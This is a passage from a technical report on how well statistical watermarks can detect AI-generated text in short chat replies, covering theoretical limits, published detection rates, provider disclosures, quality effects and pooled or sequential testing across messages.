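The detector averages these scores over the whole text. It cannot recompute the seeds for the first four tokens of a reply unless it has the text before them. If someone submits the parcel message on its own, the detector can score only 26 of its 30 tokens.

With two candidates in each match, the tournament leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over all seeds. If all eight candidates are "Leeds", then "Leeds" wins whatever its scores are. The winner's average score in the first round is ½ + (1 − *C*)/4, where *C*, the collision probability, is the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same word. When only one word is possible, *C* is 1 and the average score is 0.5, as in unmarked text. The average rises to 0.625 for an even choice between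 two words and to 0.545 for a 90-to-10 choice.

More rounds add evidence, but with diminishing returns. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes each round as using up some of a limited supply of entropy, the randomness in the model's choice of words. Extra rounds cannot increase that supply. In the toss-up example, the average score falls from 0.625 in the first round to 0.609 in the second, because the first round has often already favoured one of the words. Google generally used 30 rounds in its experiments. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) shows that weakening the mark in each round can make the combined watermark easier to detect.

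Google also describes a stronger version with more than two candidates in each match. It is easier to detect, but it changes the model's probabilities and somewhat lowers the quality of the text.

### A limit on every detector

A cleverer scheme might do better with 30 tokens, but *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit that no scheme can beat.

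Take one possible reply, *x*. A person could write exactly the same words. If the false-positive rate must stay below α whatever a person writes, then the detector can flag *x* under at most a share α of the possible keys. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the model writes *x* as its whole reply to a given prompt. The chance that the model writes *x* and the detector flags it cannot be greater than *P*(*x*), and it cannot be greater than α either. Any excess of *P*(*x*) over α is therefore a missed detection. Adding up over all possible replies gives

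share of marked replies missed ≥ Σ max(*P*(*x*) − α, 0)

Suppose the model has four equally likely ways to word a reply, so each wording accounts for 25% of replies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 1 percentage point of each 25%, or 4% of these replies in total.

If each of the three or four changeable words in the parcel message could equally well be either of two words, the message has eight or 16 equally likely wordings, and no detector can catch more than 8% or 16% of such messages at a false-positive rate of 1%. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the limit is 0.016% even with 16 wordings. A model might also reorder the sentences or add a greeting, which would raise these limits. The formula depends only on the probabilities of the possible wordings, not on the length of the reply.

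The limit disappears once no single wording has a probability above α. If each choice is between two equally likely wordings, seven choices give 128 wordings, which is enough for an α of 1%. An α of 1 in 100,000 takes 17 choices. At Every's ratio, seven choices need about 48 words (64 tokens) and 17 need about 117 words (156 tokens). Even a perfect watermark would therefore need a text not far short of the EU Code's 200 tokens to reach the stricter rate, though freer prose would need fewer.

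High entropy is not enough for reliable detection if one wording dominates. If a model answers "Thanks!" with "You're welcome." half the time and otherwise picks evenly among a million longer replies, the entropy is about 11 bits, more than Every's eight toss-ups provide. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, any detector must miss at least 49% of the replies, nearly all of them "You're welcome."

The theorem's strictest assumption is that the limit on false positives must hold for every text a person might write, not just on average. A company could reject this assumption and always flag the parcel message. The average false-positive rate would barely change, since hardly anyone would write that exact text by chance. But an employee who looked up the same parcel and typed the same sentence would be wrongly flagged every time. That is realistic in a help chat shared by employees and a model,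 so the strict assumption seems right there.

Keeping a log of replies does not avoid the limit either, because Huang and colleagues already assume that the provider can give the detector any information about the reply, including a verbatim copy.

The formula also assumes that the watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If a provider changes them, the limit falls by up to the amount of probability moved. To catch half of the replies with four equally likely wordings at a false-positive rate of 1%, the provider would have to move 46 percentage points of probability to wordings that the model would not otherwise have used, so nearly half of the customers would get an unnatural reply. The hard red list also avoids the limit by changing the probabilities, which sometimes makes the model write the wrong depot.

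### How close a better design can get

Better design cannot help much when a reply has few possible wordings, but there is plenty of room for improvement when it has many. If each token in a 30-token reply were a choice between two equally likely options, there would be about a billion equally likely wordings, and the limit would allow a detector to catch all watermarked replies even at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Yet the Gumbel method's usual score, which adds up −ln(1 − *u*), would catch only about half at a false-positive rate of 1%. A detector designed for such even choices could add up ln(*u*) instead and catch about 91% at the same rate. Both scores use the same watermark, so much of the loss comes from how the detector scores the text.

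Huang and colleagues describe a test that reaches the limit exactly. In their comparison on Llama 2, at a false-positive rate of 2%, it needed an average of 15 tokens, while the Gumbel method needed 93. Lowering the temperature setting makes the model favour its most likely words. When they lowered it from 1 to 0.3, the figures rose to about 60 and 890. At temperature zero the model always writes its most likely word, so no watermark that preserves its probabilities can work.

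However, this test needs both the model and the prompt, and the comparison did not account for editing. A provider that still has the prompt will often have the reply too, and could look it up instead. A detector without access to the model can miss marked texts at a rate up to 37 percentage points higher. This difference becomes negligible in long texts with enough entropy.

According to the same paper, the required length grows as entropy falls. If *h* is the average entropy per token, the length grows roughly as 1/*h*² for earlier schemes and as (1/*h*) × ln(1/*h*) for the best possible scheme. When *h* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the first formula rises from 100 to 10,000, and the second rises from about 23 to about 460. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these values are not token counts, but they show that better design matters most for predictable text. The formulas also assume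 that the model draws every token independently from the same probabilities, which is not true of real prose.

Tsur and colleagues look for watermarks that work better on predictable text, starting with schemes that give each token a yes-or-no score, as a green list does. If the most likely token can have a probability of up to 90%, the best such scheme can guarantee to raise the green share by only about five percentage points without changing the model's probabilities. A text made up entirely of such tokens would be about 55% green, and by the earlier formula the test would need about 1,570 of them for a 1% false-positive rate. Their SimplexWater scheme reaches this limit, so further work on yes-or-no scores cannot raise the guarantee.

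HeavyWater therefore lets the scores vary more widely. Suppose one word has a 90% chance and the other 10%. The watermark has to use the rarer word one time in ten, but it can do so when that word's score is furthest above the other's. The larger those differences are, the more each use of the rarer word adds to the total. The Gumbel method is a special case of this approach, and HeavyWater improves on it by drawing scores from a distribution with more extreme values. In the paper's tests, HeavyWater and SimplexWater needed fewer tokens than the rival schemes to reach the same statistical confidence.

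This helps less with a 30-token reply, which may contain no extreme scores because they are rare by design. If an unmarked reply that short gets an extreme score by chance, it has few other tokens to offset it. Tsur and colleagues found the normal curve very accurate at 300 tokens, ten times the length of the parcel message.

Cryptographers have a stricter aim, which is a watermark that nobody without the key can detect, even by comparing many replies. In the first scheme of this kind, by Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir, the watermark starts only after the text has accumulated enough entropy, so a short reply could end before it begins.

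Later schemes of this kind can survive substantial editing, but most need a lot of entropy in many of the tokens. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) lowers this requirement to the equivalent of an even choice between two words in a constant fraction of the tokens. Its watermark can survive random replacement of almost half the tokens. But the theorem guarantees this only for "sufficiently long" text, without a specific number of tokens. The result makes watermarking more promising for predictable documents but does little for a two-sentence message.

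*Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a better source of randomness cannot lower this limit. Its example is a model that writes a single token, *a*, *b* or *c*, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1/4. The formula gives a minimum miss rate of (1/2 − 1/4) + (1/3 − 1/4) = 1/3.

In the best scheme, the key supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The model writes *a* if the number is below 1/4, *b* if it is between 1/4 and 1/2, and *c* if it is between 1/2 and 2/3. In each of these ranges, the detector flags only the matching token. If the number is above 2/3, the model writes *a* or *b* in the proportions needed to restore its original probabilities, and the detector flags nothing. Flagging *a* there as well would catch more marked text, but a person who wrote *a* would then be flagged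 more than a quarter of the time.

This detector has to know the model's probabilities to set the ranges. When He and colleagues also let the designer choose the distribution of the random numbers, the minimum stays at 1/3, but the detector can use one fixed rule for every model. The key's random numbers then have to be tailored to what the model is likely to write. These results are for whole texts, and a working system would have to adapt them to a model that writes one token at a time.

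Better design can therefore bring a watermark closer to the limit but cannot lower the limit itself. To detect more of the replies that have only a few likely wordings, a provider has to accept more false positives, let the model write less natural replies, or test several messages together.

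## What tests and deployed watermarks show at chat length

Published detection rates for 200-token texts range from 39% to 100% at a false-positive rate of about 1%, depending on the watermark, the model and the detector. The parcel message is much shorter. In a test on 25-token texts, the detector identified only 30% of the marked ones.

### Detection rates from 25 to 400 tokens

The 25-token result comes from *OpenMarkX* (2025), which presents a watermark called OpenMark for open models. The test cut 200 marked outputs from a small model, Granite-4.2-3B, to their first 25, 50, 100 or 200 tokens and compared them with human-written web text of the same length. Detection rose to 71.5% at 50 tokens and 93.5% at 100. The detector uses the first ten words only as context, so it scored about 13 of the 25 tokens and would score about 18 of the 30 in the parcel message.

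Other recent watermarks do worse at these lengths. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes one for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. At 50 tokens, its detector caught about a third of marked texts from one model and a quarter from another. *RMCW* (2026) uses an error-correcting code to help the mark survive deletions and reports 55.5% at 100 tokens.

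The most relevant test for today's chatbots is of SynthID-Text, because Google and Anthropic both use versions of it. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran the public version on two open models, using 500 open-ended questions. The detector caught 39% of marked replies at 200 tokens and less than 60% at 400. OpenAI's figures for its own watermark, textGrain, are much better. Rijo reports detection rates of 80% at 200 tokens and about 95% at 400.

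| Watermark, model and text | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | Longer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMark, Granite-4.2-3B | 30% | 72% | 94% | 100% | – | *OpenMarkX* |
| WoE, OLMoE | – | 33% | 54% | – | – | *WoE Wrote It?* |
| WoE, DeepSeek | – | 25% | 49% | – | – | *WoE Wrote It?* |
| RMCW | – | – | 56% | 88% | 96% at 300 | *RMCW* |
| SynthID-Text, Gemma-2-9B, open-ended questions | – | – | – | 39% | 59% at 400 | Nemecek and colleagues |
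| SynthID-Text, Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended questions | – | – | – | 39% | 56% at 400 | Nemecek and colleagues |
| textGrain, OpenAI, psychology text | – | – | – | about 80% | about 95% at 400 | Rijo |

All of these detection rates are for a false-positive rate of about 1%. The gap between SynthID-Text and textGrain does not prove that OpenAI's watermark is better, because the two were tested differently. OpenAI tested textGrain on psychology text, which leaves plenty of freedom in wording, and says detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text with the simplest detector, although Google has also released a trained one. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures for that comparison.

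The square-root rule behind the *z*-score gives a rough estimate of how these two detectors would perform on shorter text. If a marked text's average score grows with the square root of its length, OpenAI's 80% at 200 tokens falls to about 50% at 100 tokens and about 15% at 30. SynthID-Text's 39% falls to about 20% at 100 tokens and 7% at 30. These estimates are for open-ended prose, so they are probably too high for a message that is mostly a depot, an arrival time and a deadline.

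The tests may also overstate how well watermarks work in short text generally, because *OpenMarkX* and *WoE Wrote It?* both truncate long texts instead of having a model write short replies. A complete 50-token answer to "Where is my parcel?" can vary much less than the first 50 tokens of an essay, which leaves less room for a watermark.

Even in a long text, the opening may carry a weaker mark than the rest. *TANGO* (2026) found this with a watermark for diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text out of order. The average score took about 78 scored pairs of tokens to reach *z* = 4, a threshold that about one unmarked text in 30,000 would pass. The paper had predicted 69 pairs, based on the strength of the mark over whole texts of up to 128 tokens.

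### False positives in short messages

A detector also needs a different threshold for each text length. A short text has fewer tokens to average over, so its score varies more by chance. When *OpenMarkX* applied the threshold for 200 tokens to shorter human-written texts, the false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 8.2% at 50 tokens and 22.4% at 25. On a platform with a million unmarked 25-token messages a day, that detector would wrongly flag 224,000. Setting the threshold separately for each length brought the rate down to 1.2% or less.

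Common phrases can cause false positives too. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, explain that language favours certain word sequences, so a key that favours the same sequences will give unmarked text high scores. They therefore tried 50 keys for each setup and kept the one that behaved best on unmarked text. They then checked the false-positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents averaging 715 tokens. *TextSeal* (2026) reports a similar check on a million Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each.

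Neither check provides much evidence about customer service. Help-desk employees write "Thank you for your patience" and "Is there anything else I can help with?" far more often than Wikipedia's editors do. If a provider's key happened to favour those phrases, a detector that worked well on Wikipedia could keep flagging the same employees' messages as AI-generated. A provider could test for this with a large set of human-written support messages, cut to the lengths people actually send.

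### Marks that carry a message or that anyone can check

Some watermarks also carry a short message, such as a model version or an account number. *Look It Up* (2026) reports that its detector recovered messages of up to 24 bits almost every time, and for most models it did so even in 127-token texts. A 24-bit message has about 16.8 million possible values, enough for model versions but too few to give every user of the largest chatbots a separate number. The paper recommends the method for comments, product reviews and social media posts.

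This is a strong result for about 95 words, but the parcel message is less than a quarter of that length. The paper's published detection curves also come from Llama 2 7B, an old and fairly small model. Newer models usually leave fewer word choices for embedding a watermark.

Watermarks that the public can check currently need much more text. *DHMark* (2026) describes one that anyone can verify without the provider's secret key, and it worked most reliably between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. No unmarked text was mistaken for a marked one, but each setup used only 30 prompts, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 10%.

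All these figures are for unedited text, except where a test includes edits. Rewriting weakens or removes a watermark. In 2023 tests, detecting a green-list watermark after strong human paraphrasing required about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

### Translations and polished drafts

The type of task can matter as much as the length. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026), in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, tested a green-list watermark on several tasks. When a Llama 2 model continued news articles, the detector caught 92% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. When a small Gemma model translated German passages of eight to ten sentences, it caught 11%. The models differ, but translation also allows far fewer acceptable next words than continuing a news story.

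Single translated sentences were even harder to detect. The detector caught 37% of marked sentences, and only 57% of the sentences it flagged were marked, so a customer would learn almost nothing from a flag. If the test contained equal numbers of marked and human-written sentences, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 27%.

Le and colleagues get better results by choosing among whole sentences. "Your parcel should arrive by noon" and "Expect delivery before midday" mean the same thing, but once a model has written "Your parcel", it can no longer produce the second. Their method, SeqMark, samples complete sentences, uses a key to sort the likely ones into valid and invalid groups, and tries to output a valid one. With the translated passages, it detected every marked text at a 1% false-positive rate, and translation quality stayed about the same.

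SeqMark also did better on single sentences, catching 77%, but its false-positive rate, again assuming equal numbers, was about 23%. A high rate is hard to avoid because a lone sentence gives the detector only one yes-or-no result. If a quarter of the likely sentences are valid, an unmarked sentence will pass by luck one time in four, and both sentences of the parcel message will pass one time in 16. Nine unmarked sentences would all pass only about once in 262,000.

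SeqMark's detector needs the model, the original prompt and an exact copy of the sampled sentences to recreate the groups, so a provider could usually look up the reply instead. A faster version uses a small neural network to avoid the resampling, but its detection rate on single sentences was 75%, compared with 85% for the original version in the same comparison.

Employees may also draft a reply themselves and ask a model to polish it. Fernandez and colleagues at Meta studied a similar case by having models rephrase existing text with a watermark switched on. For each result, they calculated a *p*-value, the chance that an unmarked text would score at least as high.

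In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B rewrote English Wikipedia text into passages of 400 to 600 tokens, two or three times the EU Code's threshold. At a temperature of 0.8, the median *p*-value was about 0.015, so a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would miss more than half the passages. At a temperature of 1, the median fell to 0.00015. The watermark was harder to detect in French, where the median was about 0.15 at the lower temperature. A polished two-sentence reply would contain much less evidence than any of these passages.

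### Code

Many of a coding assistant's replies are short, and code has to be exact. Fernandez and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on two collections of Python problems, whose solutions averaged 80 and 180 tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and a temperature of 1, the detector caught 4% of the programs that Llama-3.1-8B had rewritten. It caught almost none from the 70-billion-parameter version, whose output was more predictable.

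Raising the temperature to 1.4 increased the smaller model's detection rate to 41%, but the share of programs that worked fell from 92% to 71%. In some working programs, the watermark came mostly from new variable names. In one example, the model changed "number" to "n", "verdict" to "result" and "divisor" to "i". These changes gave a *p*-value of about 0.003 in 57 tokens, low enough for a 1% threshold but not for a 0.1% threshold.

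SynthID-Text had the same problem in the tests by Nemecek and colleagues. A marked program outscored an unmarked one only about 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell those pairs apart. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of those from Gemma reached 200 tokens.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude

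Anthropic announced Claude's version of SynthID-Text in August 2026. According to Anthropic's support page, it now covers the newest Claude models and several older ones, as far back as Claude Opus 3. It also covers the smaller Haiku models, which a parcel company might well choose for a help chat. Anthropic does not say how long a passage must be for the signal to be reliable.

Anthropic's explanations of other difficult cases are also useful but contain no figures. If an employee asks Claude to fix only the grammar and punctuation of a reply, only the corrections can carry a mark, and Anthropic says there may be too few of them for the mark to be detected. A translation should carry more of the mark because Claude chooses every word, but the results of Le and colleagues suggest that the mark would still be very hard to detect in a single translated sentence.

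Anthropic says that the watermark "isn't applied" where the output has to be exact, as in much of code, but that it can appear where the wording is free, as in code comments. The software may switch the watermark off whenever the model has little choice, or the watermark may stay on but have no effect there. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to disclose any such cut-off and the share of output that falls below it. The EU's marking duty covers code and other constrained text, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of such text goes unmarked.

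Anthropic has not published its watermark's strength, false-positive rate, or detection rates by length, so the 39% that Nemecek and colleagues measured at 200 tokens is only a rough guide to Claude. Claude's rate could be higher if Anthropic uses a stronger setting or a better detector, but Claude's word choices are probably more predictable than those of the two small open models tested, which would lower the rate. Nemecek and colleagues argue that providers could safely publish their settings, because the settings contain no information about the key.

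### What other large providers do

OpenAI was later than Anthropic to mark text. Its guidance for business customers, *EU AI Act*, at first listed watermarks only for images and audio. OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let outside researchers test it on short replies.

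textGrain leaves part of each word choice to ordinary chance, unlike the Gumbel method. This keeps replies varied but weakens the link between the text and the key. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) calculated how much harder this makes detection in very long texts where the model nearly always picks its most likely word.

Suppose the chance that the model picks a word other than the most likely one falls from 10% to 1%. For the basic version of textGrain, the length needed to detect an unedited text grows roughly a hundredfold. For the Gumbel method, it grows only about tenfold with the best possible detector, but the usual detector loses this advantage. This analysis gives growth rates, not token counts, so it doesn't show how well either method works at 30 tokens. It suggests that textGrain will have particular trouble with predictable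 text, which fits OpenAI's weaker results for mathematics.

Google has watermarked text in its Gemini apps since 2024, longer than any other large provider. According to InfoQ (2026), Google has also released its text watermark for use with open models. Its public detector can return "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain". For most 30-token messages, "uncertain" would be the right result, and a company that reported it as a yes or no would overstate what the test can show.

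Meta and Microsoft have both signed the EU Code. Meta's researchers work on text watermarks, and the code for their rephrasing study is in a public repository called TextSeal, the same name as the watermark in the 2026 paper. But this research does not establish that replies from Meta's own chatbot carry a mark. Claude's watermark is present when customers use Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service, but that does not show whether text from Microsoft's own models is watermarked.

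### Does a watermark make short text worse?

SynthID-Text's standard setting preserves the model's probabilities on average over all keys, so a 30-token reply is as likely to be good with the watermark as without it. Quality suffers only if a provider strengthens the mark. Kalina Bontcheva's remark that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts is therefore misleading if applied to the watermarks now in use.

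Experiments with prose support this. Nemecek and colleagues generated three replies to each of 500 questions: one with the watermark, one without it from the same random starting point, and one without it from a different starting point, to show how much two ordinary replies differ. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, changed by 0.3% with the watermark. In blind comparisons, an AI judge showed no clear preference, and the watermarked replies won 50.1% of the time for one model and 51.5% for the other. *TextSeal* likewise reports no meaningful difference in quality across 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in several languages.

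Their code test is more informative about short outputs, since most of the programs were under 200 tokens. With Gemma, 61.8% of watermarked programs worked, against 61.4% of unmarked ones. With Llama, watermarking lowered the share from 63.8% to 60.7%, a small drop but too large to attribute to chance. The drop is surprising because the watermark is supposed to preserve the model's probabilities. It may occur because that guarantee holds on average over many keys, while a real system reuses one key. Programs repeat sequences such as "for i in range(", so an unlucky key could favour the same poor continuation each time.

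Stronger marks can reduce quality much more. In tests by Le and colleagues, CodeLlama-7B solved 33.8% of short Python problems without a watermark but only 15% with a green-list watermark, and the detector still caught only 31% of the marked programs. Another method, which marks only the tokens where several options are plausible, kept the success rate at 33.2% and doubled the detection rate to 62%. But its false-positive rate was probably about 16%, if the test contained equal numbers of marked and human-written programs. For single translated sentences, the green list did no measurable harm to quality but was nearly useless as a mark.

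Automatic quality scores can miss small changes that matter to a reader. Fernandez and colleagues show a passage from *A Christmas Carol* that a model rewrote with the Gumbel watermark. The watermark is clearly detectable, with a *p*-value of about 1 in 59,000, and the similarity score is 0.904 out of 1. Yet Scrooge no longer mentions the crumb of cheese, and "more of gravy than of grave" has become "more of gristle than of flesh", which loses the pun. The model might have made the same changes without a watermark, so the example is not evidence against the watermark. If a model changed "before noon" to "this afternoon" in the parcel message, the similarity score might barely fall.

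Google's live test on Gemini avoided this problem by using ratings from real users, and it presumably included many short replies. However, Google ran the test itself and reported only overall results, so a problem confined to short replies could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic says it saw no effect on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests, but has not released matched replies with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues note that a provider could produce these by changing a single setting. Having people judge a few thousand pairs of short customer-service replies would test Bontcheva's claim directly.

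Reusing one key is known to make replies to the same prompt more alike. This might annoy a novelist who asks for ten opening lines, but a parcel company probably wouldn't mind giving nearly the same answer to everyone who asks how to change a delivery address.

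## Whether many short messages can be tested together

Watermark detection software can add up the evidence from a whole conversation, or from everything one account sent in a month, and test the total. This would suit the parcel company's help chat, where each reply is short but the account may send hundreds a day.

### How the evidence adds up

With a green-list watermark, several messages can be tested together by counting the green tokens in all of them and running the usual test on the total. If 70% of marked tokens are green, the single-message formula gives 208 tokens as the length needed to catch 95% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Seven 30-token messages would be enough, since they contain 210 tokens. At a similar false-positive rate, a test on any one of those messages would miss the watermark about 99 times in 100. SynthID-Text's detector can score only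 26 tokens of each 30-token message, so it would need eight messages to reach 208.

Pooling messages also eases the theoretical limit on detecting replies with few possible wordings. One message with eight equally likely wordings is too predictable for a reliable test. But if the model chooses each wording independently, three such messages have 512 possible combinations, enough to remove the limit at a false-positive rate of 1%. Six have 262,144, enough to remove it at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

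There is little published evidence on pooling chat replies, but related work supports the idea. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) proves that, for images, averaging scores over a batch makes both kinds of error fall exponentially with batch size. *Rent-a-RAG* (2026) watermarks the documents that a question-answering system consults, then pools up to 60 of the system's answers to look for traces of the watermark. The pooled test succeeded in 29 of 30 audits when 53% of the sentences in the documents carried the mark, and in 19 of 30 when 30% did. This is a different kind of watermark, so the numbers don't apply to chat, but unmarked text would weaken a pooled chat test too.

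### What a pooled test assumes

The seven-message figure assumes that a model wrote all seven messages. If an employee wrote half of them, the overall green share falls to 60%, and the test needs 863 tokens, or about 29 messages. Halving the share of AI messages roughly quadruples the number needed:

| Share of messages a model wrote | Overall green share | 30-token messages needed at 1% false positives | At 1 in 100,000 |
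|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 4 | 7 |
| Half | 60% | 13 | 29 |
| A quarter | 55% | 53 | 117 |
| A tenth | 52% | about 330 | about 730 |

Changing models has the same effect. If the parcel company moves from Claude to ChatGPT halfway through the month, testing with Anthropic's key will find nothing in the second half. Someone could test the history with every provider's key, but each extra key adds another chance of a false positive. A provider might also replace its own key, and the detector would then need the right key for each message. Nemecek and colleagues say that an independent audit of a watermark should include key management.

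Repeated phrases are a bigger danger in a pooled test than in a single message. Suppose an employee types 100 messages of 30 tokens, each beginning with the same ten-token greeting, and by chance seven of those ten tokens are green. A detector that counts the greeting every time will find about 200 more green tokens than expected, which gives a *z*-score of 7.3, far above the stricter threshold of 4.26. A ten-token greeting has at least seven green tokens about one time in six, so many employees would be wrongly flagged this way.

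*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that one unmarked text of 256 tokens got a *p*-value of 10⁻²¹ because it contained a repetitive bullet list. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that counting repeats only once brings the measured false-positive rate close to the calculated rate.

Correcting for repeated text weakens detection only a little in ordinary prose. In *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025), about 15% to 20% of the data consisted of repeats, and this did not substantially reduce detection. The correction would weaken detection much more for a help desk that relies on templates, because a hundred copies of one reply provide only as much evidence as the first.

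The tester also needs the whole history, or at least a sample chosen without looking at the scores. If someone tests 100 unmarked messages separately and pools only the seven highest-scoring ones, the combined *z*-score will typically be about 5, so an accuser could make almost any regular correspondent look like a chatbot.

### How much of a history is AI-written, and which parts

A positive pooled result shows that some of the text probably carries the mark, but not how much. With a green list, a 60% green share could mean that a model wrote half of the messages, with a 70% green share, or all of them, with a 60% share. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* that no method can distinguish these cases using only the green counts.

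The Gumbel method gives each token a number between 0 and 1, which carries more information than a yes or no. In unmarked text, 10% of these numbers fall below 0.1. In marked text, only 1% do if every token was a choice between two equally likely words. On that assumption, if 5.5% of the numbers in an account's history fall below 0.1, halfway between the two rates, about half of the tokens carry the mark.

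This estimate depends on knowing how predictable the marked text is. When one word has a 90% chance and the other 10%, about 7% of the numbers fall below 0.1, close to the share in unmarked text. Someone who assumed the two words were equally likely would conclude that a history made up of such word choices was only about a third AI-written, even if a model had written all of it.

Li and colleagues therefore calibrate their best estimator on marked text from a similar open model. They tested it on sets of 500 documents, each with 500 generated tokens, and its average error ranged from 0.4 to 7.5 percentage points. Both extremes came from Llama 3.1 8B with the same news prompts. The error was 0.4 points at a temperature of 1 and 7.5 points at 0.7, where the model's word choices were more predictable. A chat history is also much smaller than these sets. With 30 messages of 30 tokens each, chance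 alone would give the simple toss-up estimate a standard error of about eight points.

Finding the marked parts is harder than estimating their share. In *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models*, Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar (2025) present WISER, a method that looks for stretches of text with unusually high scores. They hid five marked segments of 100 to 300 tokens in texts of 2,500 tokens. With the Gumbel method, the overlap between the segments WISER found and the true ones was 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

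All the methods Bonnerjee and colleagues compared did worse on 60-token segments with 30-token gaps. Editing also reduced the overlap in 500-token texts from two small models, from about 0.93 without edits to 0.65 and 0.83 when they edited 10% of the tokens, and to 0.35 and 0.49 when they edited 25%.

A chat history has an advantage over these texts because the software already records where each message begins and ends. If the parcel company's model covers the night shift, ten AI replies in a row form a 300-token block, which WISER could probably find. If the model and an employee take turns, each marked segment is only 30 tokens long, half the length of the shortest segments in the tests.

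Wang, Ma and Ma (2026), in *Query-efficient scan-and-search watermark localization*, propose BELL, a method that could limit wrongful accusations in this kind of search by controlling the expected share of human-written tokens among the tokens it flags. It gives each block of text an evidence score that averages at most 1 if the block is unmarked, and it requires a higher score when it flags less of the text. To keep that expected share at 5% in a history of 100 equally long messages, BELL would need a score of at least 2,000 to flag a single message, or at least 40 for each message to flag 50.

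BELL also saves computation by sampling a few tokens throughout the text and then concentrating on promising areas. In one test, it found 90% of the marked text after checking 23% of the tokens, whereas an earlier method had to check about 90%. But a 30-token message can rarely produce a score of 40. With the Gumbel method and a standard scoring formula, a marked message would typically reach only about 17, even if every word were a toss-up. The software could therefore show with near certainty that a model wrote half of the history without being able to identify any single AI-written message.

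### Testing as messages arrive

An ordinary threshold is meant for one test on a fixed amount of text. If a platform repeats the test after every message, an honest sender risks being flagged each time. With enough messages, a score that moves only by chance will cross any fixed *z* threshold. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026) report in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* that the false-positive rate of ordinary tests "quickly explodes" under repeated checking.

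Their alternative, called an e-process, keeps a score that starts at 1. Each new token multiplies the score by a factor that averages 1 if the text is unmarked. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever turning one euro into 100,000. In the same way, an unmarked history has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever reaching a score of 100,000, however often the platform checks the score.

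Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*, give a simple version for the Gumbel method. If a token's number is *u*, the factor is

(1 − λ) / (1 − *u*)^λ

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ at one half, a token with *u* = 0.99 multiplies the score by 5, and one with *u* = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. If every token in a marked text were a toss-up, the best setting would be one third, and the score would typically reach 100,000 after about 120 tokens, or four short messages.

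Human-written messages pull the score down. If an employee types ten messages before the model takes over, the score will typically have fallen below one billionth, and it would then take about 12 of the model's messages to raise it to 100,000. The score would fall less in a version of the test that adjusts λ to the evidence so far. The platform could also reset the score for each conversation, but every reset would add another chance that an honest sender is flagged.

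Both teams tested their methods on text from small open models and set a 5% limit on false positives. Under continuous checking, the new tests stayed within the limit, while the ordinary ones far exceeded it. Su and colleagues found that their recommended version detected marked text about as well as ordinary tests. They also simulated human edits to 10%, 30% and 50% of the tokens after the first 50, and every method needed more text as the share of edited tokens rose. These experiments used single continuous texts, so nobody yet knows how well the tests would work on a real chat history full of templates.

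The version by Luo and colleagues needs only a running score, so a platform could delete each message after scoring it. But the software would still have to keep a record of the phrases it had scored, to avoid counting the same greeting more than once.

### Screening a whole platform

The results of mass screening depend heavily on how common AI messages are. Suppose a platform tests a million 30-token messages one at a time, and a model wrote 5% of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.8% and a detection rate of 43%, the detector would correctly flag about 21,600 messages and wrongly flag about 7,700, so about one flag in four would be wrong. It would also miss more than 28,000 AI-written messages. If only 1% of the messages were AI-written, wrong flags would outnumber correct ones by almost two to one.

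Detectors report *p*-values, as *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains, and these are easily misread as the probability that a person wrote the text. In the example with 5% AI messages, a false-positive rate of 0.8% still leaves a 26% chance that a flagged message came from a person.

Pooling messages by account would greatly improve these results. Suppose the million messages came from 10,000 accounts with 100 messages each, and a model wrote every message on 500 of them. A pooled test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would catch practically all 500 and wrongly flag about 0.1 accounts on average. If those 500 accounts used a model for only a tenth of their messages, the test would catch about 2% of them. Pooling therefore works well for finding fully automated accounts, but not people who sometimes ask a chatbot for help. An operator could also spread messages over many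 accounts, leaving too little text on each to test.

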